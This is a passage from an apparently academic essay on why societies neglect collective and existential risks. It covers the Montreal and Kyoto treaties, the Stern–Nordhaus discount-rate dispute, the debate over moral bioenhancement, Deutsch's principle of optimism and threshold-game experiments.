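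Every country that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met its target for 2008 to 2012, although Sunstein and Barrett had both expected some members to miss theirs. Some countries met their targets by buying permits from others, and the financial crisis helped many. Canada, which was far above its limit, withdrew. The treaty failed mainly because the United States had stayed out and the fastest-growing economies had no emissions limits.

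Trade penalties would be harder to use for climate. Customs officers can identify a refrigerator that contains CFCs, but they can't tell by inspecting a product how much carbon was released in making it, because that depends on how each factory gets its electricity. Barrett also doubts that governments would carry out very damaging trade threats or regard them as legitimate, so he recommends separate agreements for different gases and industries. Barrett (2002) had earlier proposed that countries jointly fund research and agree on technical standards, which would require less policing.

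Even if emissions cuts became cheaper, their benefits would still be uneven across countries, as Orszag and Dinan (2008) of the US Congressional Budget Office pointed out. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that 2.5°C of warming would cost India about 4.9 per cent of its income, the United States 0.45 per cent and China 0.22 per cent. The United States and China, the two largest emitters, therefore appeared to have some of the weakest selfish reasons to act, although Nordhaus and Boyer thought that both could suffer enormous losses in a climate catastrophe.

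### What the comparison means for the two explanations

Factual ignorance doesn't explain the contrast well. The Antarctic hole and the scientific reviews that followed did help win over European governments on ozone. But negotiators in 1987 lacked firm proof of what had caused the hole, whereas by 1997 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body, had reported a discernible human influence on the climate. Magraw is right that the effects of warming were far less certain than those of ozone loss, but governments that wanted to wait could have found reasons in both cases.

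Technical ignorance explains more. Chemists could replace CFCs in the United States at an estimated cost of about 21 billion dollars, and the actual cost was lower. In 1997 nobody could replace coal, oil and gas so cheaply. This supports Deutsch's optimism about technical remedies, but the substitutes for CFCs depended partly on political will. The American ban on CFCs in aerosols gave companies a reason to look for substitutes, and the prospect of a treaty meant they could expect to sell them worldwide. If a society waits for a cheap remedy before it regulates, companies may have too little reason to develop one.

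Values explain the difference poorly, because there is little sign that they changed. The United States led on ozone and refused on climate, while Britain did the reverse. In 1997 Britain's emissions were already 5 per cent below the 1990 level, so its 8 per cent target required less sacrifice than it seemed to. Narrow values that were present in both cases cannot explain why the results differed, but they may still have been necessary for the failure on climate. Sunstein cites one study which infers from American laws that the country values a foreigner's life at 1/200 of an American's. If that is even roughly right, the United States would rarely pay much to protect people elsewhere, and Montreal succeeded because it seldom required the country to do so.

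The two cases also differ in how many people had to change. A few companies made CFCs, and most users hardly noticed the replacement, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. Cost is probably the most important difference, but a comparison of two treaties cannot separate its effect from the effects of how many producers there were, how vivid the harm was or how uncertain the science was.

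### What the oil companies knew

Companies that understood climate science deliberately caused some of the public's ignorance about it. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents from Exxon and its successor ExxonMobil and 72 scientific papers by their staff. Twelve of these, dated 1977 to 2003, contained 16 projections of future temperature. The company's scientists produced 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

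The researchers then compared each projection with the warming that followed. Ten of the 16 projections (63 per cent) matched it within statistical error. Some graphs contained several scenarios, and counting each graph or table once gives 10 matches out of 12 (83 per cent). On average, the company's scientists predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, in line with academic and government scientists of the time. They also predicted that human-caused warming would first become detectable around 2000, give or take five years.

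A projection with wide error bars passes this kind of test more easily, so the researchers also scored accuracy against a forecast of no change, where 100 per cent would be perfect. ExxonMobil's own models averaged 72 per cent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent. Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to check their work, but anyone can do so by comparing the projections with the temperature record.

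In public, however, the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote in 2000 that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions, and on television in 2005 he mentioned sunspots and the wobble of the Earth. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group formed in 1989, lobbied against emissions limits, and in 1998 a team assembled by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to persuade ordinary citizens that climate science was uncertain. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public.

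Five of the twelve documents were published papers, and university scientists had reached the same results, so the company had no discovery to hide. It cast doubt on facts that any government could look up. CFC producers had done the same in the 1970s, but they largely stopped once they could profit from substitutes. How long an industry keeps casting doubt seems to depend on how much money it would lose if the facts were accepted.

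Manufactured ignorance supports the knowledge side when explaining voters' failure to act, and the values side when explaining executives'. Voters misled by the campaign lacked knowledge, and correcting their beliefs might have led them to support action, a possibility that later surveys and experiments have tested. Executives who had read their own scientists' memos already knew the facts, so hearing them again would have changed nothing. They would have had to care more about the people at risk, or face a law that penalized deception. For the public as a whole, the immediate cause of failure was ignorance, which was partly caused by other people's narrow concern.

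Ordinary ignorance stays corrected once people learn the facts, but a company with a motive and a budget can keep raising new doubts as fast as teachers can answer them. The industry could also organise more easily than its victims, because a few large firms can share the cost of a campaign through a trade association. Still, deception explains only part of the failure. In 1997 the senators objected mainly to the cost and to the exemption for developing countries, and European governments that accepted the science still chose targets that suited them.

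### What the distant future is worth

People who agree about the science can still disagree about how much to spend, and in one famous dispute the effect of their values can be calculated. The economist Nicholas Stern estimated in a 2006 review for the British government that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of 5 to 20 per cent of world income, and he recommended deep emissions cuts at once. Nordhaus replied in 2007 that the cuts should start small and grow. Most of their disagreement came from the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce a future cost to compare it with a present one.

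Both men used a formula named after the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, δ (delta) is the rate at which wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later, and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The term η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. The product ηg discounts future costs because the people who bear them will probably be better off.

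Stern set δ at 0.1 per cent, η at 1 and g at 1.3 per cent, which gives a rate of 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5 per cent, η at 2 and g at about 2 per cent, which gives 5.5 per cent. To find the present value of damage 100 years from now, divide it by (1 + r) multiplied by itself 100 times. For damage of 1 trillion dollars the results are as follows:

| | Rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's values and growth forecast | 1.4% | $249 billion |
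| Stern's values, Nordhaus's growth forecast | 2.1% | $125 billion |
| Nordhaus's values, Stern's growth forecast | 4.1% | $18 billion |
| Nordhaus's values and growth forecast | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

Stern would spend up to 249 billion dollars today to prevent this damage and Nordhaus only 4.7 billion, about a fiftieth as much. If both accepted the same growth forecast, their different choices of δ and η would still make these amounts differ by a factor of 14 to 26. If they shared Stern's values and disagreed only about growth, the amounts would differ by a factor of two. When Nordhaus put a near-zero δ like Stern's into his own climate model, the best carbon price for 2015 rose about tenfold. This is close to the counterfactual test of changing values while leaving beliefs alone, although it changes the values in a model rather than those of a government.

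The calculation exaggerates the gap somewhat. In Nordhaus's model, growth slows and the discount rate falls with it, so 5.5 per cent is more accurate for the first decades than for the whole century. At an average of 4 per cent, the damage would have a present value of about 20 billion dollars.

Growth is a factual matter, though nobody can know it a century ahead. Stern treated δ and η as ethical choices. He thought a person's date of birth should not affect how much her wellbeing counts, and he kept δ slightly above zero only because humanity might not survive to suffer the damage. His δ of 0.1 per cent a year implies about a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a century, so even his main ethical parameter depends on a belief about existential risk.

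Nordhaus chose δ and η together so that his model would reproduce the returns investors actually earn. Chosen this way, the two parameters describe how people behave, and he objected to replacing them with the ideals of one philosopher or government. But deciding that policy should follow the market is itself an ethical choice. Interest rates reflect how living people trade their own present against their own future, and the people of 2100 do not take part in those trades.

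Choosing a high discount rate isn't necessarily selfish, either. Someone who cares deeply about equality will choose a high η and hesitate to make poor people today pay to benefit richer people later. The economist Partha Dasgupta criticised Stern on these grounds. He calculated that in a simple economy without technical progress, Stern's parameters would require the present generation to save about 97.5 per cent of its income.

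That argument depends on later generations being richer. If disasters made people 1 per cent poorer each year, Nordhaus's own values would give a discount rate of minus 0.5 per cent, and future damage would count for more than the same damage today. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the small chance of such a catastrophe could matter more than anything else in the calculation. The Ramsey rule is least useful for extinction, because nobody would be left whose consumption could grow or shrink.

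Different discount rates also weaken the contrast between Montreal and Kyoto. The Environmental Protection Agency counted skin cancer deaths up to 2165, so its estimate of the national interest in 1987 included Americans not yet born. It also used a fairly low discount rate, which Sunstein admits may show some altruism towards future Americans. Nordhaus and Boyer used higher rates for Kyoto, and found that its American benefits would have needed to be about 27 times larger to cover its costs. A lower rate could close much of that gap for damage a century away, but far less for damage in the next few decades.

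### Gardiner on moral corruption

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner thinks people easily set such concern aside when acting on it becomes expensive. In a 2006 paper and the book *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011), he describes climate change as several problems at once. Countries leave the work to one another, each generation leaves it to the next, and existing moral and political theories offer little help with either problem. The generational problem is worse than an ordinary tragedy of the commons, because later generations cannot bargain with earlier ones or punish them. Each generation gains by leaving the burden to the next, even if it wishes earlier generations had acted differently.

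Gardiner adds that this position corrupts people's reasoning. Those who benefit from delay have a motive to accept weak arguments for it, such as exaggerated doubts about the science, and to settle for treaties that look impressive but require little. He illustrates this with John Dashwood in Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*, who promises his dying father to look after his stepmother and half-sisters. Dashwood plans to give the sisters 1,000 pounds each, but his wife talks him down to 500, then to a small yearly income, then to an occasional present, and finally he decides that helping them move house is enough. Each step sounds reasonable to him, so he breaks his promise without ever deciding to.

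Gardiner's explanation is based on values, but it predicts that those values will also produce ignorance. It resembles Williams's account of motivated ignorance, except that Gardiner blames people for their ignorance.

The strongest objection to Gardiner's account of moral corruption is that almost any argument for doing less can be dismissed as corrupt. Nordhaus's motives don't determine whether he is right about the discount rate, so a critic who accuses him of rationalising still has to find the mistake. The ozone treaty is another problem for the account. Some CFCs last for a century, so the generation of 1987 could also have left the damage to later generations, but it chose to act. Gardiner can answer that the temptation was weaker because acting was cheap. That is plausible, but it means that moral corruption alone does not predict when a society will fail to act, and that cheaper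 clean energy might bring about the action that moral criticism has not.

### Jamieson on why the effort failed

The philosopher Dale Jamieson thinks a wider range of causes combined to stall climate policy. *Reason in a Dark Time* (2014) covers the period from the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, where governments promised to prevent dangerous climate change, to the 2009 Copenhagen conference, which ended without binding limits on emissions. He blames organised denial, the difficulty scientists and politicians have in understanding each other, and an American political system in which a minority can block a treaty. He also thinks evolution prepared people to notice sudden movements of medium-sized objects, not the slow accumulation of an invisible gas.

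His most distinctive claim is that climate change does not count as a wrong under ordinary morality. He asks readers to imagine that Jack steals Jill's bicycle, which is clearly wrong, and then changes the story in steps. In one version, Jack is among many strangers who each take a single part of the bicycle. In another, he and Jill live on different continents, and she loses her bicycle through a chain of events that began when he ordered a used one from a shop. In the last, Jack lives centuries before Jill and uses up materials that people would need to make her one. Jill ends up without a bicycle in every version, but by the last one few people feel that Jack has done anything wrong.

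Jonas had argued in 1979 that ethics had fallen behind technology, and Jamieson's example shows where. People who drive and heat their homes may be kind, well informed and opposed to harming others, but fail to see their own behaviour as harm. They seem to lack a concept, rather than knowledge of the facts or concern for the victims, and Jamieson did not expect people to develop a new concept quickly.

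CFCs are a difficulty for Jamieson's account because they also harmed distant strangers through many tiny contributions, and ordinary morality was no better prepared for them. American consumers nevertheless gave up aerosols before the law required it. Jamieson could reply that those consumers feared getting skin cancer themselves, so they did not need a new moral idea. If so, the lack of such an idea matters only when self-interest and cheap technology are not enough. His long list of causes raises a separate problem, because removing any one of them might not have changed the outcome. That may well be true, as it was in the earlier worked example, but it makes his account hard to test and gives reformers little guidance about which cause to address first.

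## 2008 to 2018: moral enhancement against the claim that knowledge is enough

Six years before Jamieson published *Reason in a Dark Time*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had also concluded that ordinary morality could not cope with modern technology. In a 2008 paper, and then in the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they called for urgent research into drugs, genetic changes and other forms of moral bioenhancement. The bioethicist John Harris, who became one of their most persistent critics, thought that education and science were humanity's best protection, and that better knowledge would achieve most of what Persson and Savulescu wanted from bioenhancement.

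### The argument of *Unfit for the Future*

Persson and Savulescu start from the claim that it is much easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same extent. Anyone with a car could kill several pedestrians today, but most drivers will never have the chance to save as many. Technology has multiplied this power to harm. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they wrote that a few states acquired the means to destroy the world around the middle of the twentieth century. They expected many more people, perhaps millions, to acquire such means in this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism.

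They call the worst outcome Ultimate Harm, an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. This is narrower than Bostrom's existential catastrophe, because permanent stagnation wouldn't count, and even human extinction might not if animals with worthwhile lives survived.

The next premise is about evolution. For most of their history, humans lived in groups small enough for everyone to know each other, and their tools affected only their surroundings and the near future. Persson and Savulescu place altruism and a sense of justice at the core of morality. Both dispositions developed under those conditions and mostly extend only to members of the group. As a result, according to *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* (2022), people care more about the near future and their own circle than about distant strangers, large groups, future people or animals.

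These biases also affect democratic governments because most voters share them. A politician who asks for large sacrifices on behalf of foreigners or descendants will probably lose. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had suggested that liberal democracy might be the end of history, meaning the final form of government. BioEdge's *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?* quotes Persson and Savulescu's reply that democracy seems more likely to "bring history to an end in a different sense".

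Cognitive enhancement, which raises people's ability to know and reason, would not solve the problem by itself. It would speed up science and so put dangerous technology in more hands before anyone had become more trustworthy. Persson and Savulescu concluded that humanity should look for safe ways to strengthen altruism and justice directly. In 2008 they thought such treatments should be compulsory if anyone developed them. In *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) presented the treatments more modestly, as one part of a response that also included cultural and social measures.

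Their argument covers two dangers. A terrorist who releases a virus wants people to die, whereas most people who cause climate change merely care too little to stop. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) makes a similar distinction between deliberately destructive technologies and harm that results from apathy. A treatment against apathy might work if it reached enough voters, but a treatment against malice has to reach almost everyone, because the few people it missed could still cause a catastrophe.

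A calculation shows how demanding the second task is. Suppose a million people have the power to destroy humanity, and each has a 1-in-100-million chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The table gives humanity's chance of surviving a century with and without a treatment that halves everyone's chance of attempting it.

| People with the power | Nobody treated | Everybody treated |
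|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 61% |
| 10 million | less than 0.01% | 0.7% |

The figures are invented, but they show why Persson and Savulescu feared that technology would advance faster than morality. They also show that once ten times as many people have the power, even moral enhancement that halves everyone's malice would leave almost no chance of survival. Keeping dangerous materials away from half of those people would reduce the risk just as much, without changing anyone's character.

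### Is it really easier to harm than to benefit?

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, called the first premise "manifestly absurd". Persson and Savulescu had cited the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, and claimed that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in so short a time. Harris answered with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a Dutch film director who in 2009 tackled a man trying to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. Schuringa probably saved all 290 people on board in a comparable time. Vaccination has saved far more people.

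Persson and Savulescu replied that a rescuer has to wait until others are in danger, and few people ever get Schuringa's opportunity, whereas drivers have daily opportunities to kill. The campaign that eradicated smallpox took ten years and had to cover every country, while spreading an infection takes less time and medical knowledge.

They added that a killing does more harm than a rescue does good, because a human life continues only if countless conditions all hold at once. Removing one condition destroys a person's whole future, but restoring one only helps to make that future possible, so the rescuer can claim only part of the credit.

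This addition conflicts with the same paper's definition of a benefit, which is making people better off than they would have been without the action. A passer-by who pulls a drowning woman from a river gives her the rest of her life, which is exactly what she would have lost if he had pushed her in. The premise is more convincing as a claim about how often people have the chance to kill or to save. *Summary of Unfit for the Future* (Persson and Savulescu, 2015) still opened with the premise.

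Even the weaker version matters for extinction. Harris argued that if a madman can destroy the world instantly, someone else can save it just as quickly by killing him first. But the world may need saving again the next day, from somebody else or from an asteroid. Defenders have to succeed every time, because one successful attack would be enough.

### Harris on reason, education and science

Harris thought that many apparently bad motives rest on false beliefs. The philosopher Thomas Douglas had proposed that weakening certain emotions, such as a strong aversion to some racial groups, could make people morally better. Harris replied that racism, unlike a fear of spiders, involves false beliefs about the people disliked, which evidence can correct. He credited education, public disapproval and legislation with a dramatic decline in racism over the past century. That example only partly favours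 the ignorance explanation, since laws and disapproval can change people's behaviour without teaching them anything.

Harris also pointed out that many disasters happen without anyone intending harm. The astronomer Martin Rees had warned in *Our Final Century* (2003) that someone merely incompetent could cause a catastrophe, and later remarked that a global village will have its global village idiots. Making such people kinder wouldn't make them more careful. Kindness wouldn't stop an asteroid or a new disease either, and delaying science would mean the deaths of people its discoveries could have saved. Harris also doubted that any drug could remove hatred of innocent people without weakening hatred of torturers, which he considered part of a sound morality.

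Persson and Savulescu accepted that incompetence is dangerous. They had claimed only that moral improvement is necessary for safety, not that it is sufficient. They were also less confident that racism had declined so much, and mentioned the killings in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. Above all, they argued against Harris from his own admission that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. Teaching people what they already know will not help.

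The two sides returned to this point in 2016. Harris argued in *How to Be Good* that a person who feels little sympathy for the world's poor needs only to know what is right and that he ought to do it. If his will is weak, Harris added, he needs something like "stiffening the sinews" rather than moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu (2016) answered in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* that stiffening the sinews can only mean strengthening motivation, which was what they had proposed. Harris (2016) replied in *Moral Blindness* that improving morality is different from strengthening the motivation to be moral. The distinction matters for fanatics, who become worse as they grow more determined, but it doesn't address people who hold the right beliefs and fail to act on them.

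The historical evidence is better for Harris than this exchange suggests. Persson and Savulescu claimed that people have improved little morally since the time of Socrates and the Buddha, compared with the progress of technology. But they quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, rather than 100 million, if they had been as deadly as those of typical tribal societies. If that estimate is right, the death rate from war fell by a factor of twenty without any biomedical treatment. Education, trade and stronger states may all have contributed, so the fall doesn't show that knowledge alone was responsible, but it does weaken the claim that traditional methods achieve little. Persson and Savulescu replied that one outbreak of violence could now kill everyone, but this is about the power of weapons rather than how far people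 can change.

The evolutionary origin of a bias does not show that only biological intervention can correct it. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* (2021) argues that what matters is whether a disposition is undesirable and whether people can change it, rather than where it came from. Persson and Savulescu agreed that education can influence dispositions with a biological basis, and denied only that education would be enough.

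Harris's last major objection was about freedom. He quoted Milton's God, who made people "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argued that goodness has no merit if nobody can choose evil. Persson and Savulescu answered with a dilemma. If people can be free even though prior causes determine their choices, a drug that gives them better motives leaves them as free as naturally kind people. If freedom requires choices that nothing fully determines, then no drug can fully determine them either. But this answer leaves out who administers the drug. A state that forces its citizens to take it has restricted their freedom before the drug has any effect.

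Persson and Savulescu later imagined a God Machine, a computer that reads everyone's mind and cancels any decision to commit murder, torture or rape. In *Enharrisment*, they conceded that such a machine would restrict freedom and would not count as moral enhancement, but thought it might still be justified. Harris wrote that he would not want to give up freedom for survival, though he might lack the courage to choose freedom. Knowing more about the danger would not settle this disagreement, because the two sides value freedom and survival differently.

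### Does the cure need the science it is meant to control?

Improving morality by medical means would first require a great deal of new science. In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Fenton thought this left Persson and Savulescu with a dilemma, because slowing science would delay the treatment, while speeding it up would give malicious people more ways to do harm.

She also attacked their comparison of scientific progress with a lottery. They had written that it would be "almost crazy" to accept a 1 per cent chance of losing everything for a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. Fenton objected that the gain from science is small only for people who already live well, and could be very large for those who face disease or crop failure. A person who turns down a lottery ticket also keeps what she has, but a society that turns down new technology still has to deal with climate change, which better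 scientists might help to solve.

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *The turn for ultimate harm*, replied to Fenton with a stronger claim than before. They suggested that technological development had become a change for the worse, all things considered, once it provided the means of Ultimate Harm, and would remain so until people could handle those means responsibly. But they said they did not want to halt research, because it was needed to find a way to improve people morally. They asked why scientists couldn't pursue both cognitive and moral enhancement.

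In *The current debate*, the bioethicist Vojin Rakić defended most of their position but thought they had not answered Fenton's point that moral bioenhancement depends on scientific progress, including cognitive enhancement. He proposed developing moral and cognitive enhancement together. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese similarly warned that opposing cognitive enhancement would also hold back moral enhancement.

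Doing both makes sense only if the protective discoveries come first, and nobody knows how to ensure that. A drug that makes biologists smarter would also help the few who want to build weapons. A government could reserve the drug for trustworthy people only if it could identify them reliably, in which case it could already keep the others out of dangerous laboratories.

### Who would take the treatment?

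Persson and Savulescu regard climate change as a tragedy of the commons that self-interest cannot solve, so they think people need stronger altruism and a stronger sense of justice. Critics reply that this argument defeats itself, because getting people to take a moral enhancement treatment is also a tragedy of the commons.

In Hardin's pasture, an extra cow earns its owner 70 dollars after his share of the damage and costs the other nine herdsmen 270 dollars between them. He would leave the cow at home if he valued another man's dollar at slightly more than a quarter of his own, so even a fairly weak moral enhancement pill would save the pasture. But a selfish herdsman who takes the pill gives up 70 dollars, so he would much rather the others took it. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (2014) reviews the same worries on a larger scale, that unenhanced people would exploit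 the enhanced and that each country would wait for others to start. The herdsmen could agree to force the pill on everyone, but if they can enforce that, they can also enforce a limit on cows and do without the pill.

A defender's best reply is that many people are weak-willed rather than selfish. A smoker who wants to quit will pay for something that reduces the craving, and a person who wants to be more generous might do the same. Voluntary enhancement would then be possible for people who already have the right values.

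Some evidence suggests that demand for moral enhancement would be low. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a later reply to Harris, Douglas cites a survey about nineteen traits that medicine might enhance. Respondents were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness. This doesn't prove that they were indifferent to others, since the question was hypothetical and they may have hesitated to alter traits that seemed central to who they were. But it does suggest that voters would be hard to persuade.

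Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, nevertheless insist on consent. They think that forced treatment could lead to totalitarian rule, and that losing freedom is itself a degree of existential harm. They also reject Harris's optimism about knowledge, since someone can learn that racial prejudice is wrong without becoming motivated to act on it. Voluntary enhancement suits the problem of apathy, where a willing majority might be enough to change policy, but it fails against malice, because someone who wants to kill everyone will refuse the drug. If all the dangerous people in the earlier calculation refused it, the chance of survival would not change, however many others agreed.

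Compulsory treatment could make some of the same people more dangerous. In a 2017 paper in *Bioethics*, Torres pointed out that not all dangerous people lack moral concern. Someone who thinks the world contains too much suffering to be worth preserving, or that humanity is destroying the rest of nature, might want to end human life out of compassion. A drug that strengthened compassion could make such a person more determined. Because enhancement could make some malicious agents more dangerous and others less so, Torres concluded that it should be either compulsory or not available to the public at all.

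Persson and Savulescu partly answer this by saying that sympathy needs sound moral judgement to guide it, and that they want people to feel more sympathy only in response to good reasons. But then the treatment is safe only for people who already reason well, and a drug for sympathy does not teach reasoning. Harris would say that these fanatics need better arguments, and in their case he seems to be right. In *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, Agar (2015) raises a related worry about ordinary people. He thinks no pill is likely to produce better judgements directly, and fears that attempts to greatly improve motivation would leave moral thinking unbalanced.

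Someone would also have to decide what counts as an improvement. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014) argues that if people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu believe, the policies they write for the programme will be deficient too. Russell raised the same problem about his benevolent physiologists. Flawed people often write rules better than their own conduct, so the objection doesn't defeat the proposal, but it is a strong reason not to give any government the power to decide which motives its citizens may have.

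### What drugs and brain stimulation have achieved

Sotala's *Book review* notes that *Unfit for the Future* spends only about one chapter on enhancement itself and proposes few concrete methods. Persson and Savulescu had admitted in 2011 that suitable techniques were not imminent and might arrive too late. They argued that such techniques were possible in principle because altruism and fairness have a biological basis, citing similarities between identical twins. They also cited evidence that women are on average more empathetic than men, and suggested making men more like women in this respect. But twin studies measure how far genes explain the differences between people, and don't show that any treatment could raise average levels of altruism or fairness.

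Experiments so far have changed only narrow aspects of behaviour. In 2010 the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant. The volunteers became more likely to say that it was wrong to harm one person to save several, but less likely to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game. The drug may therefore have made them more reluctant to hurt others but less ready to resist injustice, whereas Persson and Savulescu wanted to strengthen both altruism and a sense of justice.

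Oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, once looked more promising. Early work suggested that it increased trust, but a larger replication in 2020, which included one of the original authors, found no overall effect. In experiments Carsten De Dreu and colleagues published in 2010, oxytocin made men more cooperative within their own group and more willing to attack a threatening rival group first. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (2017), a review of attempts to alter brain activity through the skull, similarly warned that greater empathy could make people kinder to their own group and harsher in retaliating against outsiders.

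A large Swedish study of medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, published in 2012, is more encouraging. Men with the condition committed about a third fewer crimes while taking medication than while not taking it. These drugs improve attention and self-control, so Harris could call them cognitive enhancement while Persson and Savulescu could call them moral enhancement. Carter and Gordon (2014), in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that nobody can cleanly separate the two aims. But committing fewer crimes is not the same as caring about people in other countries or future centuries. None of these studies produced lasting concern of that kind, and no regulator has approved a drug to make healthy people more moral.

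### Deutsch's principle of optimism

David Deutsch makes a much broader claim for knowledge than Harris does. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that all evils come from insufficient knowledge, a view he calls the principle of optimism.

Deutsch begins with physics. He argues that people could achieve any change in the world, such as curing a disease, if they had the right knowledge, unless a law of nature forbids it. If something else always stopped them, whatever they learned, that barrier would be a regularity of nature, and therefore a law itself. Removing an evil is also a change in the world, so Deutsch concludes that if no law of nature forbids it, the only remaining obstacle is that people don't yet know how.

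The last step does not follow if "knowledge" has its usual meaning. A landlord might know that a staircase is dangerous, know how to repair it and be able to afford the repair, but do nothing because only his tenants use it. More knowledge might remove the danger, perhaps by showing the tenants how to force him to act. But his indifference is also a cause of the danger, because he would already have repaired the staircase if he cared more about the tenants.

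Deutsch believes people can discover moral truths much as they discover scientific ones, so he can reply that the landlord lacks moral knowledge. Or he can say that the tenants do not know how to persuade the landlord. Either reply would work against every counterexample, so even Persson and Savulescu could accept the principle. They think humanity lacks a safe method of making people more altruistic, which is a gap in knowledge. A principle compatible with their diagnosis cannot help anyone decide whether ignorance or narrow values explains the neglect of existential risk.

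Some of Deutsch's other claims are more informative because they could be wrong. He thinks societies should respond to danger by creating knowledge faster, and that open societies will stay ahead of their enemies because they tolerate criticism and correct their mistakes. The second claim seems plausible for a long contest between countries, but it is less reassuring about a lone attacker, who doesn't need to discover anything if he can copy what open societies have published.

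Deutsch also criticised Rees for giving civilisation only a 50 per cent chance of surviving the twenty-first century. He called such forecasts prophecy, because the outcome depends on discoveries that nobody can foresee. But people can't foresee dangerous discoveries any better than useful ones, so that unpredictability is no reason to expect survival either.

Deutsch and Rees debated each other in October 2015 (Deutsch and Rees 2015, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*). Deutsch defended his principle, while Rees said he was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics, and warned of possible catastrophes. Rees's position allows for dangers that people know how to reduce but don't, because governments attend to what is local and urgent.

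Deutsch could call that political ignorance, and the description is sometimes useful. The Montreal Protocol's combination of trade restrictions and payments was a discovery about institutions that later negotiators could learn from. But a good design helps only if the people in power adopt it, and some of them may benefit more from the existing rules. Rees is pessimistic about adoption, and Deutsch can call this a problem of knowledge only by broadening the definition again.

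### Can narrow concern be a kind of ignorance?

People who care only about those close to them may be making several mistakes. The simplest is ordinary factual ignorance, as when someone ignores foreigners because he believes false stories about them. Harris's remedy of education suits this case.

A person may know how many people would suffer but fail to imagine what it would be like for them. Persson and Savulescu define empathy as the ability to imagine another person's experience vividly, which makes it partly a kind of knowledge. They count it as only one component of altruism, because altruism also requires wanting the other person to be well. A skilled torturer may imagine his victim's pain very accurately without wanting him to be well.

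The hardest case is someone who has all the facts, imagines them clearly and still thinks that people born in 2300 matter less than people alive today. If it is a moral truth that a person's date of birth makes no difference to how much they matter, then he is ignorant of that truth. Followers of David Hume, who held that reason alone cannot move anyone to act, would usually say that he has made no mistake and just wants different things. An experiment can't settle this dispute, because both sides would expect him to behave the same way.

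Even if narrow concern is moral ignorance, removing that ignorance may not be enough to make people act. Internalist philosophers think that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has at least some motive to do it. Externalists think she might have none, and often cite psychopaths who can tell right from wrong but don't care. In a footnote, Persson and Savulescu explain that they need not take a side, because both accept that people sometimes act against their own moral judgement. For example, a woman who believes she ought to give to charity may have some motive to give but a stronger one to spend the money on a holiday.

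Moral knowledge would be enough only if Socrates was right that nobody knowingly does wrong. Persson and Savulescu think Harris sometimes writes as if he agreed with Socrates, though he also accepts that weakness of will is real. A follower of Socrates can insist that the woman who takes the holiday doesn't truly know that she ought to give. But if her failure to act is the only evidence that she doesn't know this, her ignorance cannot explain the failure.

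Two studies of meat-eating suggest how far moral argument can move people. In 2014 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust reported a survey of American professors in which 60 per cent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was wrong, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of professors outside philosophy. In a later experiment, Schwitzgebel and two colleagues assigned university students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The share of campus food purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat, but did not fall in the other group. Moral argument changed behaviour in this case, where acting on it required little sacrifice from the students.

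## 2008 to 2014: laboratory games that vary knowledge and concern separately

Experimenters can come close to the counterfactual test with small groups playing for money. They can give every player the same facts and change only who benefits, or keep the benefit the same and change the facts. Four experiments published between 2008 and 2014 did this. Three of them used versions of a threshold game, in which a group must jointly pay a fixed sum to avoid a disaster.

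### How the threshold game works

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, each player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they faced a known chance of losing all of it.

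Suppose that in every round two players pay €4, two pay €2 and two pay nothing. The account grows by €12 a round, exactly what the group needs, and reaches €120. The two who never paid go home with €40 each, the two moderate players with €20 each, and the two most generous with nothing. But if one of the moderate players had also paid nothing, the account would have reached only €100 and all six would probably have gone home with nothing.

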